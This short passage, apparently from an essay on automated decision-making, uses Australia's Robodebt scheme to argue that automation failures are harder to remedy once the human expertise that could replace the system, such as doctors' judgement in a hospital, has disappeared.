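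The timing of a failure matters too. Victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme could point out that officials used to check debts before sending demands, and the government still had officials who could do it. If a similar failure happened thirty years after a hospital stopped relying on its doctors' judgement, patients might be just as angry, but there might be no doctors left who could make the decisions instead.
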